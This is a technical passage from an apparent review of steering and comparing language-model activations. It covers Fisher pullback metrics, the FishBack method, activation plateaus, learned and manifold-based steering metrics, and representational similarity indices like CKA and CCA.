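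FishBack gives each step a fixed component along q, 0.3 of the step's length on GPT-2 and 0.5 on the larger models, because the minimum-Fisher-length step can make very slow progress toward the target. The rest of the step follows the part of the regularised direction (G + αI)⁻¹q that is perpendicular to q. The Euclidean ablation removes only this perpendicular part, so it tests what the metric adds.

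The measured metric G was far from Euclidean. On GPT-2 Small, the closest multiple of the identity differed from G by at least 97% of G's size at every layer. The *effective rank*, which would be 768 if G weighted all directions equally, had a median of 18 at layer 3 and 131 at layer 11. On the 8-billion-parameter models, it was between 3 and 6 out of 4,096 dimensions, although that estimate used only 50 leading directions.

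The table gives the median ratio of each method's off-target divergence to FishBack's and, in brackets, the share of cases that FishBack won. It covers all four GPT-2 layers and the early and middle layers of the larger models.

| Compared with | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive activation addition | 1.42 (69%) | 2.22 (69%) | 1.77 (71%) |
| ActAdd, from one pair of prompts | 6.52 (94%) | 3.50 (85%) | 2.93 (85%) |
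| ITI, from probes on attention heads | 2.01 (80%) | 3.08 (78%) | 3.61 (88%) |
| ReFT, a trained intervention | 2.67 (87%) | 2.20 (71%) | 1.93 (70%) |
| Representation Surgery, a fitted affine map | 1.97 (81%) | 2.75 (77%) | 2.11 (75%) |
| Euclidean ablation | 1.30 (80%) | 1.79 (70%) | 2.45 (87%) |
| Best of the five baselines in each case | 1.25 (64%) | 1.64 (64%) | 1.49 (67%) |

The last row is a demanding comparison, because it picks the best baseline with hindsight. FishBack still lost about a third of these cases.

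The Euclidean ablation gives the best estimate of the metric's own contribution. On Llama, FishBack and the ablation both reached at least 98% of the targets at these layers, so excluding failures has little effect on the ratio of 1.79. On Qwen, FishBack reached 68% to 75% of the targets and the ablation only 23% to 36%, so the ratio of 2.45 describes a minority of cases. The gap in targets reached is also hard to explain with the theory, because the part of the step that the ablation drops is perpendicular to q and so, to first order, can't change the probe's reading. Wang and colleagues take the gap as evidence that this part helps on Qwen, but the help must come from effects that the linear approximation leaves out, or from a mismatch between the probe and the concept.

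The theorem about off-target change covers more than Wang and colleagues measured. It assumes factorisable predictions, as at the final layer, and its off-target quantity has three parts: changes in the pairs' combined probability, changes in how the pairs share it, and changes among all other tokens. They report only the last part, so their results don't show whether steering "run" toward "runs" also makes "eats" more likely. They chose contexts by the same rule as Park and colleagues, so the concept tokens start with at least 70% of the probability and the last part has a weight of at most 30%. This contradicts their argument that the last part dominates because the concept tokens have a small share of the probability.

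To test whether the Jacobian is needed, Wang and colleagues also used the output-layer matrix H in place of G at the earlier layers. Off-target divergence was 1.35 to 2.72 times as high as with G on GPT-2 and 1.41 to 3.56 times as high on Qwen, while the Llama results were inconclusive. At the early and middle layers of the larger models, the direction from H had a cosine of about 0.95 with q, so it was nearly the Euclidean direction. The increase in divergence from leaving out the Jacobian tended to be larger nearer the output, which is surprising because J has fewer layers to account for there. They have no explanation for this.

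### The deepest layers

At layer 24 of Llama-3-8B and layer 27 of Qwen3-8B, about three-quarters of the way through each model, FishBack's gain over the Euclidean ablation was no longer statistically significant. Across comparisons with both the ablation and the baselines, its advantage was significant in only 1 of 18 on Llama and 2 of 18 on Qwen. At the earliest layers, it was significant in 15 of 17 on Llama and 15 of 18 on Qwen. GPT-2 showed the opposite pattern, with all 18 comparisons significant at layer 11.

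Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to a flatter metric. The ratio of G's largest eigenvalue to its smallest falls by a factor of 3 on Llama and 40 on Qwen between the earliest and deepest layers. This explanation doesn't fit Llama well, because the ratio barely changes between layer 16, where it is about 4,000 and 10 of 18 comparisons were significant, and layer 24, where it is 3,900. A ratio of 3,900 would also allow a gain of almost 1,000-fold, so this limit can hardly explain the low gain.

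The position of the probe relative to G's eigenvectors is a more promising explanation. Two measures of it barely correlated with the gain at the earliest layers of the larger models, but at the deepest layers the stronger of the two reached a correlation of 0.50 on Llama and 0.62 on Qwen. On GPT-2's layer 11 the correlation was −0.41, from only 28 cases. However, both measures rise when q points in directions with large eigenvalues, which isn't the same as spreading over directions with large and small ones. In the toy example, both are higher for the covector (2, 0), with a possible gain of 2.8, than for (1, 1), with a possible gain of 320. The correlations suggest that the geometry helps predict which cases benefit, but they don't confirm why.

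### Computing the step in a large model

Forming G for an 8-billion-parameter model would take thousands of Jacobian products at every step. Finding the cheapest step only requires multiplying G by vectors, though, and Wang and colleagues do this without ever forming the matrix:

1. To get Jv, they run the later layers from h + εv and from h − εv, and divide the difference between the results by 2ε.
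2. They multiply the result by H, using only the 1,000 most likely tokens.
3. They multiply by Jᵀ with one backward pass, the operation that computes gradients in training.

To approximate the 50 leading eigenvectors of G, they apply this to 70 random vectors, and then to 70 mutually perpendicular vectors that span the results. The 140 products take 280 partial forward passes and 140 backward passes. The 30 steering steps that follow add little computation, because they update H and q but keep the original J. Recomputing J at every step took about 30 times as long and gave worse results, apparently because of noise in the estimates.

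The Llama experiments used 10.8 GPU-hours for 450 cases, or about a minute and a half per case, and the Qwen experiments used about two minutes per case. These figures may include the baselines, but even so, this is slow for a single next-token prediction, since adding a stored steering vector takes almost no time.

### How far the local approximation holds

Under the second-order formula, steering with G never changes the model's output distribution more than steering with any other metric, for any probe, because it minimises that change. Wang and colleagues cite this as a reason why three concepts are enough for their tests. But that result doesn't establish that the formula holds for steps large enough to be useful.

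The third-order error stays below a chosen fraction η of the second-order prediction of the divergence within a radius of at most ηm/2C, where m is the smallest eigenvalue of G in the directions used and C bounds the third-order error. This radius can be tiny because m can be tiny. In synthetic models, typical steps were between 82 and 1,183 times longer than the radius, yet their direction still had a median cosine of at least 0.997 with the true best direction. The radius is therefore very conservative, and the direction can remain accurate after the predicted divergence has stopped being accurate. But these steps changed the probe's reading by only 0.1, whereas raising a concept's probability from 10% to 90% takes a change of 4.4.

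Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers*, tested the formula directly on models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They added random perturbations of several sizes at intermediate layers and compared the measured KL divergence with ½δᵀGδ. The formula predicted the divergence well at moderate sizes, but not at very small ones, where numerical noise was larger than the signal. Their results are averaged curves with R² clipped at −1, which limits the effect of the worst failures. In a separate test, at almost every layer, perturbations along G's leading eigenvectors changed predictions by orders of magnitude more than equally long perturbations in the remaining directions.

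Steering is a harder test of the formula than random perturbation, because an optimiser searches for steps with a small predicted distance. Some of those predictions will be small only because the formula is wrong.

A metric computed at one point can do badly over the distance between two words. Cavanagh, Hirst and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Geometry*, pulled the Fisher metric back to the input embeddings of Qwen3-0.6B and GPT-2 Small. They took 200 messages to a bank's chatbot and made 50 variants of each by replacing one token with a near neighbour. They then checked how well each distance ranked pairs of variants by the divergence between the model's predictions. The average rank correlations were:

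| Distance between two prompts | Qwen3-0.6B | GPT-2 Small |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Fisher metric at one prompt | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Average of the Fisher lengths at both prompts | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Fisher length added up along the straight line between them | 0.84 | 0.91 |

Adding up the length along the line works much better because the metric changes along it. The same step was typically about 1.6 times as long near the middle as at the ends on Qwen, and 4 times as long on GPT-2. The correlations in the last row are high partly by construction, because the total is the length of the path the prediction follows. Computing this total also takes more work than running the model on both prompts and comparing the outputs.

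The metric G at the original message predicted the effect of an edit no better than Euclidean distance on Qwen, with a correlation of 0.218 against 0.214 for Euclidean distance. It did better on GPT-2, with 0.354 against 0.064. Replacing a whole token is a large change at the first layer, so these results don't carry over directly to modest steering in the middle of a model. They do show that measuring G only at the original message can be inadequate.

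A large step in a direction that has zero length at one point can also have a large effect. In the earlier toy model, where the later layers square the first coordinate, the top-left entry of J is twice that coordinate. This entry is zero at h = (0, 1), so a step along the first coordinate has zero length under G. But a step of 2 raises the "yes" logit from 0 to 4 and the probability of "yes" from 27% to 95%.

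### Activation plateaus

An *activation plateau* is a region around an activation in which perturbations hardly affect what the later layers compute. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) interpolated between activations after the first layer and found that the output barely changed within a region but changed sharply with small steps at the boundaries. Untrained models had no such regions, and the boundaries grew sharper with training and model size. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) measured a plateau's width by moving an activation toward a random one and recording the point at which the activation at layer 11 had moved by 20 units.

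One possible cause is that later layers shrink perturbations. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) added vectors to the residual stream and found that each perturbation's component along the added vector decayed roughly exponentially over the following layers.

In the middle of a plateau, G correctly gives small lengths to small steps but underestimates the effect of a step that crosses the boundary. On GPT-2, FishBack recomputes G along the way, which can correct for this, but on the larger models it keeps J fixed, which makes a boundary harder to detect. Better steps may therefore exist, but this doesn't invalidate FishBack's results, because they rest on measured divergences.

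Plateaus may also have a shape that no inner product can describe. If the response to a perturbation depends on δᵀMδ for some fixed M, then the perturbations that just reach a given response form an ellipse in any plane. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this on Gemma-2-9B. They rotated activations at layer 2 toward one direction, toward another, and toward mixtures of the two, and recorded the angle at which the activation at the second-to-last layer had moved by a set amount. They then fitted the boundary

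$$|x|^p + |y|^p = 1$$

where x and y are the components of the perturbation along the two directions, each divided by the size at which that direction alone reaches the boundary. An ellipse has p = 2. With a higher p, a mixture must be larger than an ellipse would require.

The median p was 2.30 for 318 pairs of concept directions, each computed as a difference of means. Random directions, principal components and differences between randomly paired activations gave about 2. The result for concept directions also held in five other models and when KL divergence replaced distance at the later layer.

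The departure from an ellipse is small. At p = 2.3, an even mixture has to be only about 5% larger than at p = 2. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim think the true p is higher because their directions only approximate the model's features. In a toy network with known features, p was 3 to 3.4, so an even mixture had to be 12% to 15% larger than at p = 2. They interpret the pattern as error correction that suppresses noise while preserving features, but acknowledge that plateaus could have other causes, such as later layers returning activations to the region they normally occupy.

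If a model has more features than dimensions, no single M can represent it as more sensitive to every feature than to their mixtures, because M has only as many eigenvectors as there are dimensions. This limits the use of one fixed inner product for large steps, but a metric that varies from point to point can still produce boundaries that aren't ellipses.

### Effects on later tokens

G measures only the change in the next-token prediction at the steered position. Suppose a model is given "She walked to the bank" and the activation on "bank" is changed to represent a financial institution instead of a riverbank. The model may predict "and" as the next word either way, so G gives the change almost no length, even though the later text may be about money instead of water.

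The activation affects later predictions because later tokens attend to it. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that each hidden state both contributes to the next-token prediction and supplies the keys and values that all later positions use. Training shapes it for both purposes. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) likewise separates the next token's training signal from the signal that comes from later tokens through attention.

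The mathematics extends to later tokens without much difficulty. The KL divergence between two distributions over whole continuations is the sum of the expected divergences at each token. To second order, the metric for a step at one position is therefore

$$G_{\text{seq}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t J_t^\top H_t \, J_t\right]$$

where J_t is the Jacobian from the steered activation to the final activation at position t, H_t is the output metric there, and the average runs over continuations that the unsteered model generates. In the "bank" example, the later terms would give the change a substantial length. But the computation needs many sampled continuations and Jacobian products at every position in each of them.

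Two methods cover parts of this sum. The metric of Mudarisov and colleagues includes the activations of all tokens so far and measures their effect on one chosen prediction, which may come later than the activation. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* averages H over sampled texts at each position. It proves that, for a fixed length of text, the gradient of the resulting penalty matches that of the divergence over the whole sequence, with an error proportional to the square of the steering size. But the method steers just before the unembedding, where a step can influence later tokens only by changing which token comes next, so it leaves out the effect through attention, which matters at intermediate layers.

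### Averaging over contexts

G also depends on the context. A direction that distinguishes French from German may have almost no length when the next word must be a drink, but may be one of the most important in a sentence about languages. A steering vector that is the same for every input needs a metric that accounts for both contexts.

Averaging G over many contexts solves this problem, since a direction has zero length under the average only if it has zero length in every context. But averaging loses information about individual contexts. If G is diag(1, 0) in half the contexts and diag(0, 1) in the rest, the average is diag(0.5, 0.5), a rescaled Euclidean metric that treats the two directions identically, even though only one of them has nonzero length in each context.

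In *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, Bell (2026) used loss gradients to estimate such an average at the middle layers of ten models, and selected the 128 most sensitive directions. Removing each activation's component in those directions changed the predictions little, with a KL divergence of 0.06 on Mistral-7B and 0.20 on Qwen3-14B. Keeping only that component gave divergences of 5 to 10 on the larger models. So the directions with low average sensitivity contain most of what the model needs for its predictions. GPT-2 models showed the reverse pattern.

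This comparison is uneven because keeping 128 dimensions out of about 4,000 discards far more of the activation than removing 128. The estimates for the larger models are also rough, since Bell used only 200 gradients for each and the selected directions differed between two halves of the sample. But even a perfect estimate of average sensitivity would describe only the effects of small changes, and deleting part of an activation is a large change.

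## Metrics learned from activations and outputs

Computing the Fisher metric at an intermediate layer takes many passes through the model, and the result describes small steps from one activation in one context. Researchers can instead fit a metric to data in advance, so that distances take little compute later. Fitting it to the *density* of natural activations makes distance reflect which states the model normally occupies. Fitting it to *behaviour* makes distance reflect changes in output, and fitting it to *labels* makes distance reflect the differences people consider important.

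These choices can give the same step very different lengths. Rewriting a British text in American spelling replaces one common kind of activation with another and changes the predicted spelling of some words, but most people would label the two texts as equivalent. A push toward activations that no text produces is long under a density-based metric, but it may leave the output unchanged.

### Learning from labels

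In *supervised metric learning*, people mark pairs of examples as similar or different, and an algorithm fits a map L that brings similar pairs together and moves different pairs apart. A common *contrastive* version minimises

$$\sum_{\text{similar}} \|L(h - h')\|^2 + \sum_{\text{different}} \max\big(0,\; m - \|L(h - h')\|\big)^2$$

The second sum stops pushing two points apart once the distance between them reaches the margin m. If L is a matrix, the result is a fixed inner product with M = LᵀL. If a neural network replaces L, the metric varies from point to point.

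A simpler method is to group examples that people consider equivalent, such as paraphrases of one request, and set M to the inverse of the average within-group covariance. This is Mahalanobis distance with a covariance that describes only the variation people want to ignore.

Vision research has a precedent in LPIPS, a widely used measure of how different two images look. LPIPS compares the images' activations in an image-recognition network, using a learned weight for each channel. The weights were fitted to people's judgements of which of two distorted patches looked more like the original.

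People can't judge activations by looking at them, so the equivalent for a language model would need judgements of the texts the model produces from those activations. Such a metric could cover traits like flattery, which no single token expresses. But as with probes, if the flattering examples in the training data are also longer, L may respond to length instead. Even when L responds to the right difference, the model's later layers may not use that difference.

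### Curves through activations and outputs

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted one curve to a model's activations and another to its outputs. They asked Llama 3.1 8B simple addition questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, and recorded the activation at layer 28 just before the answer. They reduced the activations to 64 dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), then averaged those with the same answer to get one *centroid* for Wednesday, one for Thursday and so on. They fitted a cubic spline, a smooth curve, through the centroids and called it the *activation manifold*. They built a *behaviour manifold* in a similar way from the model's average predictions over the concept's tokens plus an "other" category. They first took square roots of the probabilities, so that length along this curve is a sum of small Hellinger distances.

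A toy version shows why the curve might matter. The seven days are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, and each day's logit is 5 times the activation's component in that day's direction. An activation at Monday's position gives Monday a probability of 76%. Along the circle, Thursday is three times as far from Monday as Tuesday is, but in a straight line only about 2.2 times as far. Halfway along the circle from Monday to Thursday, the model gives Tuesday and Wednesday 48% each. The midpoint of the straight line is near the centre of the circle, where the model gives them only 29% each and spreads the rest over the other days.

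Llama behaved similarly. When Wurgaft and colleagues replaced its activation with 50 successive points along the activation manifold, probability moved from each day to the next. Along a straight line, probability jumped between non-adjacent days, and near the midpoint unrelated tokens sometimes had more probability than any single day or other concept.

| | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
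| **Correlation with distance along the behaviour manifold** | | | | |
| Distance along the activation manifold | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Straight-line distance | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| **Energy of the steered outputs** | | | | |
| Steering along the activation manifold | 0.34 | 0.36 | 2.42 | 5.21 |
| Steering in a straight line | 0.93 | 1.09 | 6.95 | 13.49 |
| **Fit to the activation manifold (R²)** | | | | |
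| Path optimised to produce natural outputs | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| Straight line | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

*Energy* measures how unnatural the outputs are. It adds up −ln(1 − d_H²) over the 50 points, where d_H is the Hellinger distance from each output to the nearest point on the behaviour manifold. On average, straight-line steering had 2.8 times as much energy as manifold steering. For weekdays, the energies correspond to a typical Hellinger distance of about 0.08 for manifold steering and 0.14 for straight-line steering. For ages, the distances are about 0.31 and 0.49, so even manifold steering produced somewhat unnatural outputs.

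### What the correlations measure

The correlations compare activation distance with distance *along* the behaviour manifold, which can be very different from the distance between the two outputs themselves. Suppose the model is nearly certain of its answer at ages 20, 50 and 80. The Hellinger distance between any two of these predictions is then close to its maximum of 1, but the distance along the behaviour manifold from 20 to 80 is about twice that from 20 to 50. A straight-line activation distance that levels off for distant ages would correlate poorly with distance along the manifold but could track the Hellinger distance well. Wurgaft and colleagues don't report that comparison, so the correlation of 0.36 for ages doesn't show that Euclidean distance is a poor guide to how much the outputs differ.

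The near-perfect correlations for letters and ages also partly reflect the alphabetical or numerical order that Wurgaft and colleagues supplied, which makes distance along either curve grow with the number of steps between two answers. Even if the 90 steps between neighbouring ages varied at random and independently on the two curves, with a standard deviation of half their average length, the two sets of distances would still have a correlation of about 0.99. Weekdays and months are a better test because their order came from the activations, through each centroid's angle in the first two principal components.

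The steering results are stronger evidence, since they measure what the model outputs after an intervention. But the two methods differed in more than their paths. Manifold steering replaced only the 64-dimensional part of each prompt's activation, while straight-line steering replaced the whole activation. This may explain some of the difference in energy. Steering along a straight line within the 64 dimensions would have separated the effect of the path from the effect of replacing the whole activation.

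The curves were also based on little data. The letter task has 48 prompts for 24 letters, so each centroid averages two activations. The steering tests drew their prompts from the same tasks, so the results cover movement between answers that the curve already passes through.

Curved paths have helped in other settings too. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) steered a model's numerical predictions between distributions with means from 300 to 700 and a standard deviation of 100. Straight-line steering pushed the predictions far outside this family of distributions, while steering along a fitted spline kept them closer to it. Wurgaft and colleagues also gave Llama random walks on a 5 × 5 grid of arbitrary words, and the model had to learn the grid from the prompt. Steering along a two-dimensional surface fitted to the activations could change the row with little effect on the column, or vice versa.

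### When density and pullback metrics disagree

Wurgaft and colleagues describe the different kinds of steering as shortest paths under three metrics, a flat one, a density metric and a pullback metric:

$$G_I = I, \qquad G_E(h) = \frac{1}{\alpha e^{-E(h)} + \beta} \, I, \qquad G_F(h) = J_F^\top \, g \, J_F + \epsilon I$$

Here $e^{-E(h)}$ is an unnormalised estimate of the density of natural activations, $J_F$ is the Jacobian from activations to the measured outputs, and g is a metric on those outputs, such as the one that gives Hellinger lengths. The constants α, β and ε are positive.

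They followed the fitted curve and never computed shortest paths under $G_E$. Whether the curve is also the shortest path depends on the constants α and β. In the circle example, the arc from Monday to Thursday is 1.38 times as long as the straight line. If the density is 1 on the circle and 0 everywhere else, the arc is shorter under $G_E$ only when $G_E$ makes a step off the circle more than 1.38 times as long as the same step on it. This requires α to be greater than 0.91β. With a smaller α, the straight line is the shortest path.

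The density and pullback metrics can also conflict. If a path crosses a region without natural activations but the outputs stay the same, the path is long under $G_E$ and very short under $G_F$. With seven days and an "other" category, $J_F$ has rank at most seven, so movement in the remaining directions of the 4,096-dimensional space has no length apart from the small ε term. Measuring the whole vocabulary may not help much, since Wang and colleagues found a very low effective rank there too.

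If the later layers in the circle example first rescale every activation to length 1, moving from Monday's position halfway to the centre does not change the output. The move's pullback length is therefore almost zero, while its density length is large. Without the rescaling, the same move lowers Monday's probability from 76% to 53%, so its length is substantial under both metrics.

Even without such free directions, the shortest paths can differ. The shortest Hellinger path from a confident prediction of Monday to one of Thursday transfers probability directly between the two days, while the path along the behaviour manifold passes through confident predictions of Tuesday and Wednesday.

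The two approaches should therefore give similar paths if leaving the activation manifold always changes the measured outputs and the path is restricted to natural outputs. For the distances to agree too, equal steps along the activation manifold must cause equal changes in output. Training does not guarantee this. Activation plateaus are a likely exception, because small departures from a natural activation barely affect the output there. *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a summary from Goodfire, the company behind much of the work, acknowledges that the geometries of representation and behaviour "need not align at all".

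The reverse test in the table met these conditions partly by design. Wurgaft and colleagues chose target outputs along the behaviour manifold and searched only the first 32 principal components for activations that would produce them. For months, letters and ages, they also penalised unusual activation lengths, because the search could otherwise drift to very large activations. They scored each path only in the directions in which the manifold path extends, so movement in other directions didn't count against it. The R² values show that the optimised paths have a similar shape to the manifold within this restricted space, but not that natural outputs would lead back to natural activations from anywhere in the full space.

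In a further experiment, on a small network that predicts video frames of a car on a hill, the choice of targets strongly affected the results. With targets on the behaviour manifold, the optimised paths were on average 0.29 units from the activation manifold, compared with 2.22 for straight lines. The optimised paths left the activation manifold when the targets were instead on the unrestricted Hellinger path.

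However, the close agreement in the first case is nearly guaranteed, because Wurgaft and colleagues defined the network's "output" as a softmax over the Euclidean distances from its activation to 128 points on the activation manifold. Any move off the manifold therefore changes the output.

### An encoder trained on output distances

Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, replaced the labelled curve with an encoder φ, a small neural network that maps each activation to a short list of numbers. They trained it so that Euclidean distances between these lists match Hellinger distances between the model's predictions:

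$$\|\varphi(h) - \varphi(h')\| \approx d_H(p, p')$$

The learned metric is $J_\varphi^\top J_\varphi + \epsilon I$, where $J_\varphi$ is the encoder's Jacobian. Training requires a list of concept tokens, but not the correct answer to each question or the order of the answers. The steering path starts as 50 points on a straight line between two centroids, which are then adjusted to shorten the path under the learned metric.

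They tested the method on versions of the same four tasks. The energies in the table are averages along each path, so they aren't comparable with the sums in the previous table.

| | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Energy** | | | | |
| Straight line | 0.101 | 0.112 | 0.026 | 0.188 |
| Labelled curve | 0.101 | 0.115 | 0.023 | 0.208 |
| Encoder | 0.009 | 0.046 | 0.035 | 0.531 |
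| **Probability of the target at the end** | | | | |
| Straight line or labelled curve | 5% | 13% | 6% | 14% |
| Encoder | 20% | 47% | 7% | 79% |
| **Intermediate answers visited** | | | | |
| Labelled curve | 37% | 82% | 59% | 95% |
| Encoder | 63% | 50% | 28% | 14% |

The encoder's paths had the lowest energy for weekdays and months but the highest for letters and ages. They also ended with the highest probability on the target in all four tasks. The metric can't be the cause, because every path ends at the target's centroid regardless of the metric. The difference must come from Oozeer and colleagues' interventions, which replaced the whole 4,096-dimensional activation for the encoder's paths but only the 64-dimensional part for the straight line and the labelled curve.

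The same difference could explain much of the lower energy for weekdays and months. When Oozeer and colleagues trained encoders within the 64 dimensions, the energy was within 0.001 of the straight line's in all 22 runs. They acknowledge that they did not include a straight line through the full space, which would show how much the learned metric adds.

For weekdays, they also computed the exact pullback metric and found almost the same paths, with points differing on average by 0.2% of the distance between the endpoints. The encoder may therefore be a good substitute for the exact metric, but the paths may also be similar because neither moved far from the straight line on which the search began.

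Oozeer and colleagues don't settle why the failure on letters and ages occurs, but they mention insufficient training as one possible cause. For ages, another possible cause is the training target, direct Hellinger distance. This distance levels off, so ages 50 and 80 are about equally far from 20, and it contains little information about the order of distant ages. The training loss gives more weight to small distances, but the weights range only from 0.90 to 1.

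An encoder that matched these distances perfectly would favour paths that transfer probability directly from one prediction to the other. The shortest such path between two predictions with no overlap has a Hellinger length of π/(2√2), or about 1.11. For ages, the outputs along the encoder's paths traced an average length of 1.10 and passed through only 14% of the intermediate ages.

On ages, the labelled curve's outputs traced paths with an average length of 8.1. Oozeer and colleagues interpret this as overshooting because it exceeds 1, the largest possible Hellinger distance, but any path through many distinct predictions must be longer than 1. Going from predicting "20" with certainty to predicting "50" and then "80" with certainty already requires a length of at least 2.2. Training the encoder on distances along the behaviour manifold, summed over small steps between similar outputs,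 might preserve the order.

### Curved paths from kernels

*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses polynomial kernel PCA, which finds principal components among an activation's coordinates and their products. The method converts an activation to these components and adds a multiple of the direction from the average example without a trait to the average example with it. It then converts the result approximately back to an activation and restores the part of the original that the components left out. Increasing the multiple moves the activation along a curved path.

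One can work out the metric behind the degree-2 version before it discards any components. If x is an activation's difference from the mean, the squared length of a small step δ is

$$2\,(\|x\|^2 + 1)\,\|\delta\|^2 + 2\,(x \cdot \delta)^2$$

The metric therefore assigns a greater length to steps farther from the mean, especially those that point directly toward or away from it. The formula depends on the dataset only through its mean, so the arrangement of the activations affects the geometry only through the choice of components.

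The results varied between traits and models. In Llama-3.2-1B, the curved method raised the probability of power-seeking answers by 47 percentage points, against 16 for the straight line. But the straight line raised ratings more for humour (55 points out of 100, against 28) and rudeness (86 against 26). In Phi-3.5-mini, the curved method raised rudeness by 100 points, against 61 for the straight line, and the probability of answers that accept human correction by 93 percentage points, against 2.

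These comparisons don't hold side effects equal between the two methods. The same strength setting also gives them different step sizes, so a very weak result for the straight-line method may be partly due to too small a step.

Raval and colleagues motivate the method by measuring how curved activation space is. They trained variational autoencoders, networks that compress each activation into a short code and then reconstruct it. For pairs of codes, they measured the shortest path between the two by how much the reconstructed activation changes along it, then divided that length by the straight-line distance between the codes. They interpret ratios far above 1 as evidence that the space isn't flat. But the two lengths are in different units, so a decoder that multiplied every code by 10 would give a ratio of 10 even for flat data. Ratios that vary between pairs could also come from a decoder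 that stretches some codes more than others.

### Generative models of activations

In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) learned the density of activations without labelled answers or a chosen curve. They trained diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic samples, on one billion activations that Llama models produced on web text. To steer, they added a steering vector as usual, mixed the result half and half with noise, and used the diffusion model to remove the noise in 20 steps. This moves the activation toward ones that occur naturally. More noise allows a larger correction but preserves less of the steering.

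The procedure corrects an activation instead of measuring a distance, but like a density metric, it is meant to keep steered activations close to natural ones. On Llama models with 8 billion parameters, it gave higher concept scores at the same fluency, as rated by a language-model judge, both for directions from a sparse autoencoder and for three personality traits. Diffusion models trained with more computation gave better results in a test of sentiment steering on a 1-billion-parameter model. The correction helped most when the steering vector was longer than a typical activation, a length at which ordinary steering tends to produce broken text.

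These tests scored the generated text for fluency but did not measure off-target distortion of the predictions. The diffusion model also corrects each token's activation separately, without using context, so an activation typical of French text counts as natural even in the middle of an English sentence.

### Outside the training data

Computing an exact pullback metric requires running the model but no training data, so the metric gives correct lengths for small steps from any activation, natural or not, with respect to whichever outputs one measures. Learned metrics lose this advantage because they depend on training data and may not be accurate for activations unlike those they were trained on.

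A density metric becomes uninformative far from its training data. As the estimated density falls to zero, $G_E$ approaches the identity divided by β, which gives Euclidean distance scaled by a constant. If the training data were all English, a path through activations on Japanese text would be as long under the metric as a path of equal Euclidean length through activations that no text could produce.

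An encoder's failures can be harder to notice. The encoder of Oozeer and colleagues consists of linear layers with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Far enough along any straight line, the set of active units stops changing, so the encoder becomes linear and its Jacobian becomes constant. The metric still gives a definite length there, but neither the training data nor the model's behaviour determines it.

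The validation data might not reveal such errors even for new weekday questions. The 1,029 prompts cover only 49 facts, each phrased 21 ways. They were split into 823 training and 206 validation prompts, and since neither number is a multiple of 21, at least one fact must appear in both sets.

Training several networks can help identify where a learned metric is unreliable. Raval and colleagues average the metrics of several autoencoders, which lengthens steps where the decoders' slopes differ. For example, if two decoders have slopes of 1 and 3, the average squared slope is 5, while the square of the average slope is 4. Shortest paths then tend to avoid regions where the decoders differ, which often contain little data. Averaging doesn't help where all the decoders have the same error.

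Luo and colleagues provide some evidence on how a learned density transfers across a modest shift, from a base model to its instruction-tuned version. They partly noised real activations, restored them with a diffusion model trained only on the base model, and measured how much the restored activations raised the language model's loss. The increase was 0.051 on the base model and 0.086 on the instruction-tuned one, so the density transferred with some loss of accuracy. Because both models come from the same pretraining, this doesn't show how well the density would transfer to unfamiliar inputs or to activations that strong steering has pushed far from the data.

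## How similarity indices work and where they go wrong

Comparing two models or two layers requires a similarity index, because their activations have no common coordinates in which to measure a step. X and Y are the two tables of activations, with one row for each of the same n inputs and one column per feature. We assume every column has mean zero, since nearly all indices start by subtracting the column means.

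### The main indices and what they ignore

*Linear CKA* (centred kernel alignment), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed in 2019, has become the most popular:

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F \, \|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

Here ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Equivalently, linear CKA is the cosine between the n × n matrices XXᵀ and YYᵀ, each flattened into a vector. These matrices hold the inner products between all pairs of rows in X and in Y, respectively. Linear CKA is high when the pairs of inputs with large inner products in one model also have large inner products in the other.

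*Canonical correlation analysis* (CCA) finds the weighted sum of X's columns and the weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate most strongly. It then finds the next best pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. These correlations are the singular values of

$$\Sigma_X^{-1/2} \, \Sigma_{XY} \, \Sigma_Y^{-1/2}$$

where Σ_X and Σ_Y are the covariances within each table and Σ_XY is the covariance between them. The index is usually their average.

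*Procrustes distance* rotates or reflects one table to fit the other as closely as possible and measures what remains:

$$d(X, Y) = \min_{Q^\top Q = I} \|X - YQ\|_F$$

*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) computes the distance between every pair of rows in X, does the same in Y, and takes the rank correlation between the two lists of distances. *Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap* finds each input's k nearest neighbours in X and in Y, then averages the fraction of shared neighbours over all inputs.

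| Index | Changes to one table that leave the score the same |
|---|---|
| CCA | Any invertible linear map, plus a shift |
| Linear CKA | Rotation or reflection, uniform rescaling, plus a shift |
| Procrustes distance | Rotation or reflection, plus a shift |
| RSA with Euclidean distances | As for linear CKA, plus any distortion that keeps the order of the distances |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Any distortion that keeps each point's k nearest neighbours |

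If two sets of activations differ only by changes that a similarity index ignores, the index scores them as identical. For example, stretching one direction a thousandfold doesn't change the CCA score, and doubling every activation doesn't change the linear CKA score.

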